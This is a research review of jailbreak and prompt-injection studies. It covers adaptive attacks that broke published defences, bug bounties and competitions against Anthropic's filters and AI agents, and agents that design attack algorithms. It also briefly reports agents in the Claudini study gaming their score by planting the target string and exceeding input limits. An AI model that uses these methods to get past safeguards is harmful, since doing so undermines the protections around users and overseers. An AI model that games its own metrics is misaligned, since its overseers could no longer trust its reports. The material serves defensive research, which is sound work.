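A reply can comply with a harmful request and still be worthless. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic broke GPT-4 43% of the time. The replies they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They concluded that researchers were counting the absence of a refusal as success, and built a benchmark of 313 requests with a judge that scores usefulness:

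$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

The judge, a language model, sets *refused* to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. It also rates the reply from 1 to 5 on how specific it is and on how convincing it is. The program rescales both ratings to a 0–1 scale and averages them, so a reply rated 3 for being specific and 5 for being convincing scores (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75.

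Souly and colleagues compared string matching and StrongREJECT with human labels on 1,361 replies. On the 0-to-1 scale, string matching overrated replies by 0.48 on average and StrongREJECT by 0.01. The trained version of StrongREJECT, which later served as the filter in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, underrated them by 0.02. This small average error is consistent with most of the replies it flagged there being harmless, because over many thousands of attempts, even an accurate judge's mistakes can outnumber the real successes.

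The formula rewards convincing answers even when they are wrong, so a fluent recipe with an error that would make it fail could still score highly. Checking correctness directly would require both dangerous questions with known answers and experts to grade the replies, so researchers have used harmless questions instead.

### The jailbreak tax

Souly and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether jailbreaks make models less capable. In one, they applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests and sent them to a model without safety training, which would have answered anyway. In the other, they applied the same jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and sent them to GPT-4o. In both, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to produce worse answers.

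Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more directly. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse questions in biology or mathematics, through instructions or further training, and then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers. Because the questions had known answers, the researchers could compare the jailbroken model with the original. They define the tax as the share of accuracy lost:

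$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{jailbroken accuracy}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

The researchers calculate jailbroken accuracy only over questions that the model answered, so remaining refusals do not count as wrong answers. On school mathematics, the 70-billion-parameter Llama got 94% right before they trained or instructed it to refuse. PAIR reduced that accuracy to about 8%, a tax of 91%. The largest tax in the study was 92%. Some attacks barely reduced accuracy, including further training and many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. An attack's success at preventing refusals did not predict its tax.

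The researchers also tested the safety training of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by rewording mathematics problems to be about dangerous subjects such as bombs. For a fair baseline, they reworded the same problems to be about harmless but unusual subjects such as unicorns. The jailbreak tax reached 26% in this test. Among Llama models, the tax was no lower for larger models than for smaller ones.

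In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reached the more worrying conclusion that a strong model can keep most of its accuracy when jailbroken. They applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, but the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 outscored an unattacked Sonnet 4.5 on all five benchmarks.

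The gap between the headline figures is smaller than it looks, because 92% is the worst case among eight kinds of attack and 7.7% is an average over 28. The attacks also differ in what they do to the question. The largest accuracy losses in Nikolić and colleagues' tests came from attacks in which another language model rewrites the prompt, while Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and ciphers that preserve the question. Both teams found that some attacks leave accuracy almost intact. In the newer study, Opus 4.6 lost about 2% of its accuracy under an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

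The disagreement over stronger models is harder to settle. The three Llama models differed in size but belonged to one generation, whereas the Claude models also differed in training and in how long they could reason. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks were ciphers, and Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models could decode ciphers that weaker ones could not. Greater capability would reduce the tax from ciphers, but it might not help a model answer a question that another program has garbled. Testing both sets of attacks on the same models would show how much of the difference this explains.

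Neither study establishes that a jailbroken model gives correct answers to dangerous questions, because both used harmless ones. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against Anthropic's deployed filters. But an attacker can choose a jailbreak that preserves accuracy, so the average loss of accuracy is a poor guide to risk. Zhu and colleagues recommend that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, not assume that jailbreaks make the model less capable.

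Jailbreaks may still substantially reduce a model's performance on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, nine jailbreaks lowered the score of a biology research agent by 40% on average. The agent was a variant of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. Some of the jailbreaks required it to write in cipher throughout, which it managed only part of the time. The researchers had adapted these jailbreaks from ones designed for single questions, and they expect that one designed for agents might reduce performance less.

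## Adaptive attacks on published defences

Much of what researchers know about testing defences comes from image classifiers, where published defences repeatedly passed their designers' tests and then failed someone else's. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that had just appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness to attackers with full access to the model, but none offered a proof. They broke six defences completely and one partly, while keeping to each paper's limits on pixel changes.

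The seven broken defences had the same weakness. Attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient towards an error in many small steps. These defences made the gradient missing, random or useless, so the attack stalled, but pictures that fooled the classifier still existed. Suppose a defence cleans each picture with a program *g* before passing it to the classifier *f*, and *g* has no usable gradient. A cleaned picture looks almost the same as the original, so an attacker can run *g* as normal but ignore it when computing the gradient:

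$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Here *x̂* is the current picture. The approximation is rough, but over many steps it is good enough to guide the attack. Where a defence altered pictures at random, the researchers averaged the gradient over many random alterations. Six of the classifiers ended up at most 9% accurate on attacked pictures. The two defences that did not depend on spoiled gradients both used adversarial training, and they kept accuracies of 47% and 15%.

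Athalye and his co-authors listed five signs that a defence obfuscates its gradients. One is that a black-box attack beats a white-box attack, which should not happen because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Another is that an attack succeeds less than 100% of the time even with no limit on pixel changes. They cautioned that the signs might not catch every case, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers began to treat the list as a sufficient test. A defence can show none of the five signs and still appear robust only because its gradients are obfuscated.

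By 2020 nearly every new defence paper included an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and broke them all. Most were no more robust than an ordinary classifier.

The designers had made many of the same mistakes. Some reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Some attacked only part of the system, for example by leaving out a preprocessing step. Others had the attack maximise a quantity that was a poor proxy for misclassification, so it would have failed even if it had found the maximum. When designers used a weak attack for adversarial training, the resulting model was often less robust than standard adversarial training would have made it.

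The successful attacks were simpler than the designers' own and used only well-known tools, so the designers could have found them themselves. Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the designers of every defence before submitting the paper. One team did not reply, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

### Circuit Breakers

A prominent defence for language models followed the same course in 2024. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes training that pushes a model's internal representations of harmful text away from those in the original model, while holding its representations of harmless text and refusals in place. The trained model should then be unable to continue a harmful answer it has started, whatever the prompt. The researchers checked this by supplying the opening words of a harmful answer, and the trained model's representations diverged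 from the original's as intended.

Circuit breakers are attractive because they do not depend on recognising any particular attack. Their designers claimed high robustness even to attacks in embedding space, which alter the numerical vectors that represent the input tokens and so are not confined to real words. A month later, Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to an existing embedding-space attack and reached a 100% success rate.

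Schwinn accepted that the result might not carry over to realistic threat models. An ordinary chatbot user cannot send vectors, so Circuit Breakers might still hold against text attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked it with text alone and also reached a 100% success rate, on requests from HarmBench.

### Twelve defences

Circuit Breakers was one of 12 published defences in that study, *The Attacker Moves Second*. Its 14 researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They chose defences of four types:

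- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks off the trusted text so that the model pays more attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. RPO adds a passage, found by automated search, that makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests.
- **Training against attacks.** Circuit Breakers is meant to stop jailbreaks, while StruQ and Meta SecAlign train a model to ignore injected instructions.
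- **Filters.** Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate classifiers that look for malicious text.
- **Secret signals.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspect text, and raises the alarm if the key does not come back. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from injected text.

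All the attacks repeatedly propose inputs, score the results and use the best candidates to propose more. Gradient attacks were used against only one defence, RPO, because they are still unreliable on text. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model reads the methods section of the defence's paper, tries an input, sees the reply and a score, and revises up to five times. Training then makes the more successful wordings more likely. In the search attack, a language model rewrites a pool of candidates using written feedback and a score from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries. In the fourth family, people write the attacks. The attackers' access ranged from the full weights to text alone.

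Most of the 12 original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO, and the gradient attack succeeded on 96%. Reinforcement learning also succeeded in every case the team tried against StruQ. Data Sentinel flagged none of the attacks, which also made the target model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. The researchers checked the successes by hand because the reinforcement-learning attacker sometimes raised its score without breaking the defence.

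They tested the other defences on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles email, calendars and similar tools while an attacker plants text in the data. The static attack in the table is the benchmark's standard injection, and the adaptive attack is the search. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed |
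|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Spotlighting made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro under either the static attack or the search. On Meta SecAlign with Spotlighting, the static attack's success rate was as low as 1%, but the search succeeded in 99% of scenarios. With Prompt Sandwiching on the same model, the success rate rose from 4% under the static attack to 99% under the search.

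The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so any defence tested against it on that model would have scored perfectly, even an ineffective one. GPT-5 Mini is also the main exception to the finding that attack success rates exceeded 90% against most defences. The search succeeded on it in 47% to 81% of scenarios. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise these rates, which is plausible but untested.

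PIGuard resisted the search best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with it in place the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. The successful injections often read like routine office procedures and contained no obvious command to ignore the user. A filter strict enough to catch them would block even more legitimate text.

Attacks on MELON give a rough measure of how much an attacker gains from knowing a defence. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacker knew nothing about MELON, and in 95% when the attacker had the paper and the implementation. Keeping the design secret would have stopped some attacks, but most would still have worked.

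### The human competition

The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. Participants wrote text for the agent to find, watched its reasoning and tool calls, and revised the text. The organisers hid the models' names and whether a defence was running. Shorter injections earned more points, which gave participants a reason to keep working after a first success.

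Participants beat every challenge. They produced 265 successful injections against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. Participants and the search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in each of these, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the participants, since there were hundreds of them and the search had one run per scenario. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the search did.

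Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that human experts now find the strongest attacks on language models, whereas optimisation found the strongest attacks on image classifiers. The competition supports this for people as a group, but the gap between a single skilled person and automated attacks was already small in 2025.

Most submissions failed. Against MELON, no more than 2.4% succeeded on any model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it. This gap is weak evidence that Spotlighting helps attackers, because the percentages describe the submissions better than the defence. The two challenges drew different participants, who put in different amounts of effort, and one skilled participant who keeps refining a working injection can raise the rate for a whole challenge.

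### Single defences and layers

The study refutes many claims that individual defences are robust, but it does not rank the defences, because the benchmarks and attacks differed. The team chose attacks that seemed likely to work. Comparisons within the AgentDojo table are more reliable, though the search results varied widely between runs.

The results are harder to apply to systems with several layers of defence, because Nasr and colleagues set out to test each defence alone. They state that combining filters did not stop their attacks, but they give no figures. Their AgentDojo results do include a test of one kind of layering. They ran Llama 3.3 70B and Meta SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training against injections, behind the same outer defences. The difference between the two models' results shows what the training added. The query counts below are medians for the scenarios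 where the search succeeded.

| Outer defence | Llama 3.3 70B: success | Llama 3.3 70B: queries | Meta SecAlign: success | Meta SecAlign: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 14 | 96% | 37 |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 14 | 99% | 37 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 100% | 17 | 99% | 37 |
| Protect AI | 94% | 22 | 94% | 61 |
| PromptGuard | 99% | 22 | 95% | 53.5 |
| Model Armor | 82% | 22 | 82% | 70 |
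| PIGuard | 61% | 45 | 64% | 93 |
| MELON | 95% | 13 | 84% | 77 |

The extra layer hardly changed the success rate, except with MELON, but it multiplied the number of queries by between two and six. An attacker practising on their own account will barely notice the difference between 22 queries and 70. But if each failed attempt carried a 1% chance of losing the account, the attacker would lose it about 20% of the time over 22 failures and about half the time over 70.

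In earlier research on image models, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested combinations of weak defences, including some designed to work together, and found them not much stronger than their parts. Both results concern layers that are weak to begin with, so they provide little evidence about a commercial system that combines strong classifiers, probes inside the model and account bans. The search attack also received each filter's confidence score, which a provider would normally hide.

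Although the study allowed the attacker a large computing budget, the query counts suggest that most of these breaks needed little computation. The median number of queries ranged from 13 to 110 across all the models and defences, and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

The team left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted data. In most of the chosen scenarios, an injection could not have changed the plan, so the attack would have failed. The team points out that such defences suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. Five of the researchers also helped to design CaMeL. The omission is reasonable on technical grounds, but the "12 out of 12" result therefore applies only to defences that try to make a model recognise or resist malicious text.

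### Who can afford to re-test a defence

Schwinn and colleagues expected independent re-evaluations of published defences to become rare. Outsiders had broken more than 50 published defences for image classifiers, but language models are much more expensive to run, and attacks on them are inefficient. They thought many researchers would lack the resources or the incentive to re-evaluate language model defences, and promised to revisit their position after a year or more.

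Schwinn and colleagues were too pessimistic about how often people would re-evaluate defences. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, and *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another re-evaluation that got past all eight of the prompt injection defences it tested. Their prediction about resources was more accurate. The largest re-evaluation involved staff from three leading AI companies, and few university groups could run a competition like the one it used.

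In June 2026, Ma, Li and colleagues at three universities released *AutoDojo*, a test that needs far fewer resources. It assumes an attacker who does not know which defence the agent uses and can see only whether an injection worked. In each of six rounds, a language model reviews the best attempts so far, suggests possible reasons the others failed and writes a new one. Each injection has to work for several user requests, since a real attacker who plants text on a web page cannot know what the next user will ask.

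The team tested the attack on ten defences and five models. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% with the stock injection to 28.0%. The rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, another filter, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI. Some of the most useful responses from defenders have been new attacks on their own work. Two of PIGuard's four designers, Ning Zhang and Chaowei Xiao, are among this paper's authors, and Chawin Sitawarin, who helped design StruQ, was one of the main contributors to *The Attacker Moves Second*.

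A small test can miss many successful attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoDojo succeeded against PIGuard only 4.6% of the time, while the search by Nasr and colleagues reached 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models differ, but the larger search also used far more queries, had access to the filter's confidence score and could tailor its text to one user request. A designer who ran only the smaller test might take the 4.6% as evidence that the defence is robust.

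### AI agents that design attacks

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs its own analysis. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do that analysis. They gave agents the code of 51 real image-classifier defences and 24 tidier versions written for a course. An agent counted as having broken a defence if it cut the classifier's accuracy by more than half.

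The best agent on the real defences, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51. An agent built on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises. Messy research code explains much of the gap. No agent broke any of the 16 defences that used an obsolete version of a programming library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it. The attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, so they were worth running even at a low success rate.

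*Claudini* (2026) asked newer agents, such as Claude Opus 4.6, to invent a better attack algorithm, which is harder than attacking one defence by hand. The agent started with the code and results of 33 published methods. It then proposed a variation, ran it on a fixed computing budget and studied the result, repeating this about 100 times. The researchers then tested the best algorithms on targets that the agent had not seen.

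One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The best published method got 19 of 40 dangerous requests past it, and the agent's best method got 32. Each attack was limited to 3 × 10^17 operations. That would take about 12 minutes on a data-centre processor running at 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which a university could easily afford.

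Against the other target, Meta SecAlign, the agent's method made the model print a chosen word in 100% of cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automatic tuning. The agent had developed its method on three smaller, unrelated models, which it tried to make output random strings of tokens, and had never worked on Meta SecAlign or on prompt injection. Strictly speaking, this was a better general attack rather than an adaptive one. Only the attack on the OpenAI filter was tailored to its target.

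The result also supports another argument by Schwinn and colleagues, that researchers should develop attacks on simple, measurable objectives and leave the vaguer question of harm for later. Attacks that target random tokens can be scored without a judge, and progress on them carried over to a hardened model. But simple objectives are also easy to game. An agent built on GPT-5.5 noticed that it could improve its score by putting the target string in its starting input, without producing a useful attack. In another run, Claude ran out of real improvements and began to exceed the input length limit and search for random seeds that happened to score well. Neither trick would have been obvious from the training score alone. The researchers caught them by reading the agents' work and testing on held-out targets.

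Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning published ideas. *Claudini* proposes that every new defence should, at a minimum, survive this kind of automated research. That is a sensible bar for open models, but the algorithms need gradients, so they cannot run directly against a closed service. Surviving is also not enough to show that a defence is robust, because the agent that failed to break it may be a poor attacker.

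### Defences that restrict the agent

The defences that have done best under adaptive testing limit what the agent can do after reading malicious text, rather than trying to recognise the text. If the limits are set correctly, rewording the injection does not help the attacker. Progent and DRIFT restrict the agent's tool calls to ones that fit the user's request. CaMeL and ROPE track where each piece of data came from, so that text from an untrusted source cannot trigger a consequential action.

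Ma and colleagues tested all four defences and sorted user requests by how much they leave open, to see where the defences helped. A request to change an address to a stated one leaves nothing open. A request to pay the bill in a certain file leaves the amount and recipient to the file, and a request to do everything on an online to-do list lets anyone who can edit the list choose the actions. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o mini, AutoDojo succeeded on 17.3% of the fully specified requests and 54.2% of those that left the action open. An injection on a to-do list can look like one more item, so a filter that searches for instructions has no way to distinguish it from the real items. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the success rate at or below 11% for every kind of request.

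AutoDojo more than doubled the attack success rate against DRIFT on three models, for example from 3.9% to 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, probably because DRIFT relies partly on a language model's judgement. DRIFT also cut the share of tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. CaMeL gave the best protection overall but reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE reduced usefulness by at most seven percentage points. ROPE's good result needs independent confirmation because Xinhang Ma is the lead author of both ROPE and AutoDojo.

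Adaptive testing has become more common but is still not standard. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (April 2026) found that most evaluations of agent security still used a fixed attack. Most also did not report how often the defence blocked legitimate behaviour. A defence that stops 95% of attacks would be impractical if it also flagged 40% of normal actions.

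The evaluations of two defences from October 2026 went further. *RATION* (2026), an access-control system for agents, let the attacker study the defence and run the agent up to 200 times per task, seeing the agent's actions and the defence's response after each attempt. Some attacks succeeded, and the paper analyses how. *APEX* (2026) optimised three published attacks, including AutoDojo, separately against each defence in its comparison. It then froze the resulting attack text and tested it only on the defence it was optimised against. This makes the final measurement repeatable, but the attacker can no longer adapt during the test.

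Agents that browse the web have had less scrutiny. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, from November 2026, notes that the only tailored attack used to test one recent web-agent defence was a fixed instruction aimed at its guard, and that another defence was tested with no tailored attack. The benchmark refines its attacks for each defence, using visible instructions that conceal their purpose. Its attacker gets at most ten rounds per page and starts afresh on each one. In the AgentDojo experiments, even the undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of 13 queries to break, so a web agent that survives ten rounds might still fail under a longer attack.

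## Human red teaming and the effort it takes to break a system

Many of the automated attacks on published defences used information that an outsider attacking a commercial service lacks, such as gradients or a filter's confidence score. Human red teamers can work without it by reading a refusal, guessing which layer produced it and trying something else. This makes them suited to testing whole deployed systems, where filters, account rules and ordinary software bugs all affect the outcome.

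In expert red teaming, a developer gives a small group of specialists access to a system and asks them to break it. A bug bounty is open to more people and pays for each finding that meets set rules. A competition adds a deadline and a leaderboard. Skilled people eventually break most systems, so the most useful result is often how much effort they needed.

### Filters trained from written rules

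The best-documented case is Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters are based on a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and block (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). In its February 2025 announcement, Anthropic gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

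A model without refusal training writes questions for every category on the list, then harmless and harmful answers to them. The team creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model generates further attacks from descriptions of those jailbreaks. Contractors supply ordinary harmless questions so that the filters learn not to block them. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new training data without waiting for real attacks.

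The first version had one filter for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. The second filter scored the reply after every token and stopped it once the score crossed a threshold, so users could read the reply as the model generated it.

### The bounty

Anthropic tested a prototype over two months through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. It counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent a total of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

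The participants were looking for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues define this as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and yields highly detailed, specific harmful information. They chose this target because a non-expert making a weapon would need help with many steps and could not tell which answers were wrong. To succeed in the bounty, a jailbreak had to get the system to answer all ten target questions. A language model compared each answer with a checklist drawn from an unguarded model's answers, and an answer passed if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score. Participants knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

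Sharma and colleagues received 113 reports. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions, and none answered all ten. When the team required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

The best reports mostly exploited the grader rather than getting past the filters. Some participants reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, and others got very long answers whose length earned them checklist points. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team found a software bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the output filter had flagged a reply. Testing the filter alone would not have revealed the bug.

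Sharma and colleagues also estimate how much a partial jailbreak would help someone. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting one at all ten steps of a process is

$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.6\%$$

They offer this only as an illustration, because it treats the steps as independent and equally hard. The result also depends heavily on how many steps the attacker needs help with. An attacker who needs help with only two has a 36% chance.

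The prototype was not a usable product. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

### The public challenge

Anthropic then built a version with a longer list of permitted subjects and smaller models as filters. On synthetic jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was within the sampling error for 5,000 conversations, although the rise was more noticeable on chemistry questions. The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

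For one week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats. Four participants passed all eight questions, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak, and that another was borderline because the attacker had to supply parts of one answer. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that the prize money totaled $55,000.

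It is tempting to conclude that cutting refusals had made the filters weaker. The numbers don't establish this. If the prototype had yielded universal jailbreaks at the same rate as the demonstration, one per 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in 4,720 hours would still have been

$$e^{-4720/3700} \approx 28\%$$

Anthropic announced cash prizes only on the third day, so the money may have contributed to the late successes, along with the accumulated work.

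The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. On a live service, it could have investigated persistent users and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

### The 2026 successor

Further testing showed that using separate filters for prompts and replies was a weakness, because each filter checked only half of the exchange. Attackers could scatter a request among harmless material, or have the model answer in terms that made sense only when read with the prompt. Such attacks also made the model less capable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with another. The gap between the scores worried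 the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find versions that reduced performance less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. It took 50% more compute to run than the old pair. To reduce this, the team added a lighter filter that screens every exchange first and passes only suspicious ones to the classifier. This first stage can be very sensitive because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, which needs almost no extra compute because it reuses numbers that the model has already computed.

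Training a probe to judge unfinished text is awkward. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same innocent paragraph, but the training label applies to the whole exchange. Ordinary training would push the probe to be half-suspicious of that paragraph. The researchers instead weight the error at each token *t* by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

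where *z̄_t* is the probe's harm score averaged over the last 16 tokens and *τ* controls how sharply the weights differ. Tokens that look harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can treat an innocent opening as innocent without penalty. A confident false alarm gets a lot of weight.

The team had red-teamers attack four systems. The team counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever a single attack got a system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

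| System | Running cost (first system = 100) | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply filters | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage system with a probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The cost clearly fell by a large amount. The refusal rate is also far below the previous year's 0.38 points, but the new design explains little of that improvement, because the rebuilt version of the old design already refused only 0.073%.

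The evidence on robustness is weaker because the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of at most one. The three newer systems together provide stronger evidence, with 8 vulnerabilities compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate. The guarded model, the questions and the bounty's terms also changed between rounds, which could have raised or lowered the numbers.

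Four attacks on the first system got answers to all eight questions, as did one on the exchange classifier. Bounty participants found no such attack on either two-stage system, despite spending an estimated 1,736 hours on the final one. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, using substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, later used automated methods to get past classifiers of this kind too.

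### Competitions on agents

Gray Swan and the institute ran a much larger test of agents in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 22 models placed in 44 simulated jobs. Participants tried to make the agents leak private data, say something forbidden, take a forbidden action or adopt a goal that conflicted with their instructions. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts for $171,800 in prizes. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed on every kind of target behaviour.

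That is about 3.4% of attempts, but the published average success rate is 12.7% because the organisers divide by user sessions, and one session can contain many attempts. Measured per session, attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

The organisers collected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models. One attack per behaviour broke 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten broke nearly all on most models. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the competition. Attacks that worked on stronger models tended to also work on weaker ones, and models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. These figures apply to an attacker who starts with a library of proven attacks. An attacker can build such a library on one model and use it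 on another, so a newly released model may be vulnerable to attacks that nobody designed for it.

The sequel, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), usually counted an injection as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and, as a new requirement, gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, an agent checking for urgent email marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. Over three weeks in late 2025, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

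The number of successful attacks on every model grew in proportion to the number of attempts throughout the competition. Participants showed no sign of running out of working attacks, even against the most robust model.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injection, because participants could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers would often have to guess both. But a three-week contest doesn't find every attack, and most of the models ran with their reasoning switched off, so attack success rates in the products people use could be higher or lower.

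The contest has since become a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026, followed by a three-week bounty on prompt injection against agent software in commercial use. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, which covered 24 models, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

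### Hours to a jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute times how long its own experts take to jailbreak models. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the effort needed for certain kinds of malicious request differs by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, gives times that fit this ratio in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for FAR.AI. He says the time needed to jailbreak some models went from ten minutes to seven hours over six months (Davies, 2025).

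The time needed to break a model varies as much by subject as it does between models. Davies puts it at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, because developers have concentrated their safeguards on a few serious subjects. A model can therefore look very robust in its developer's report and still produce toxic text for social media users. Across providers, the latest models took the team from about 30 minutes to about five hours to break. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

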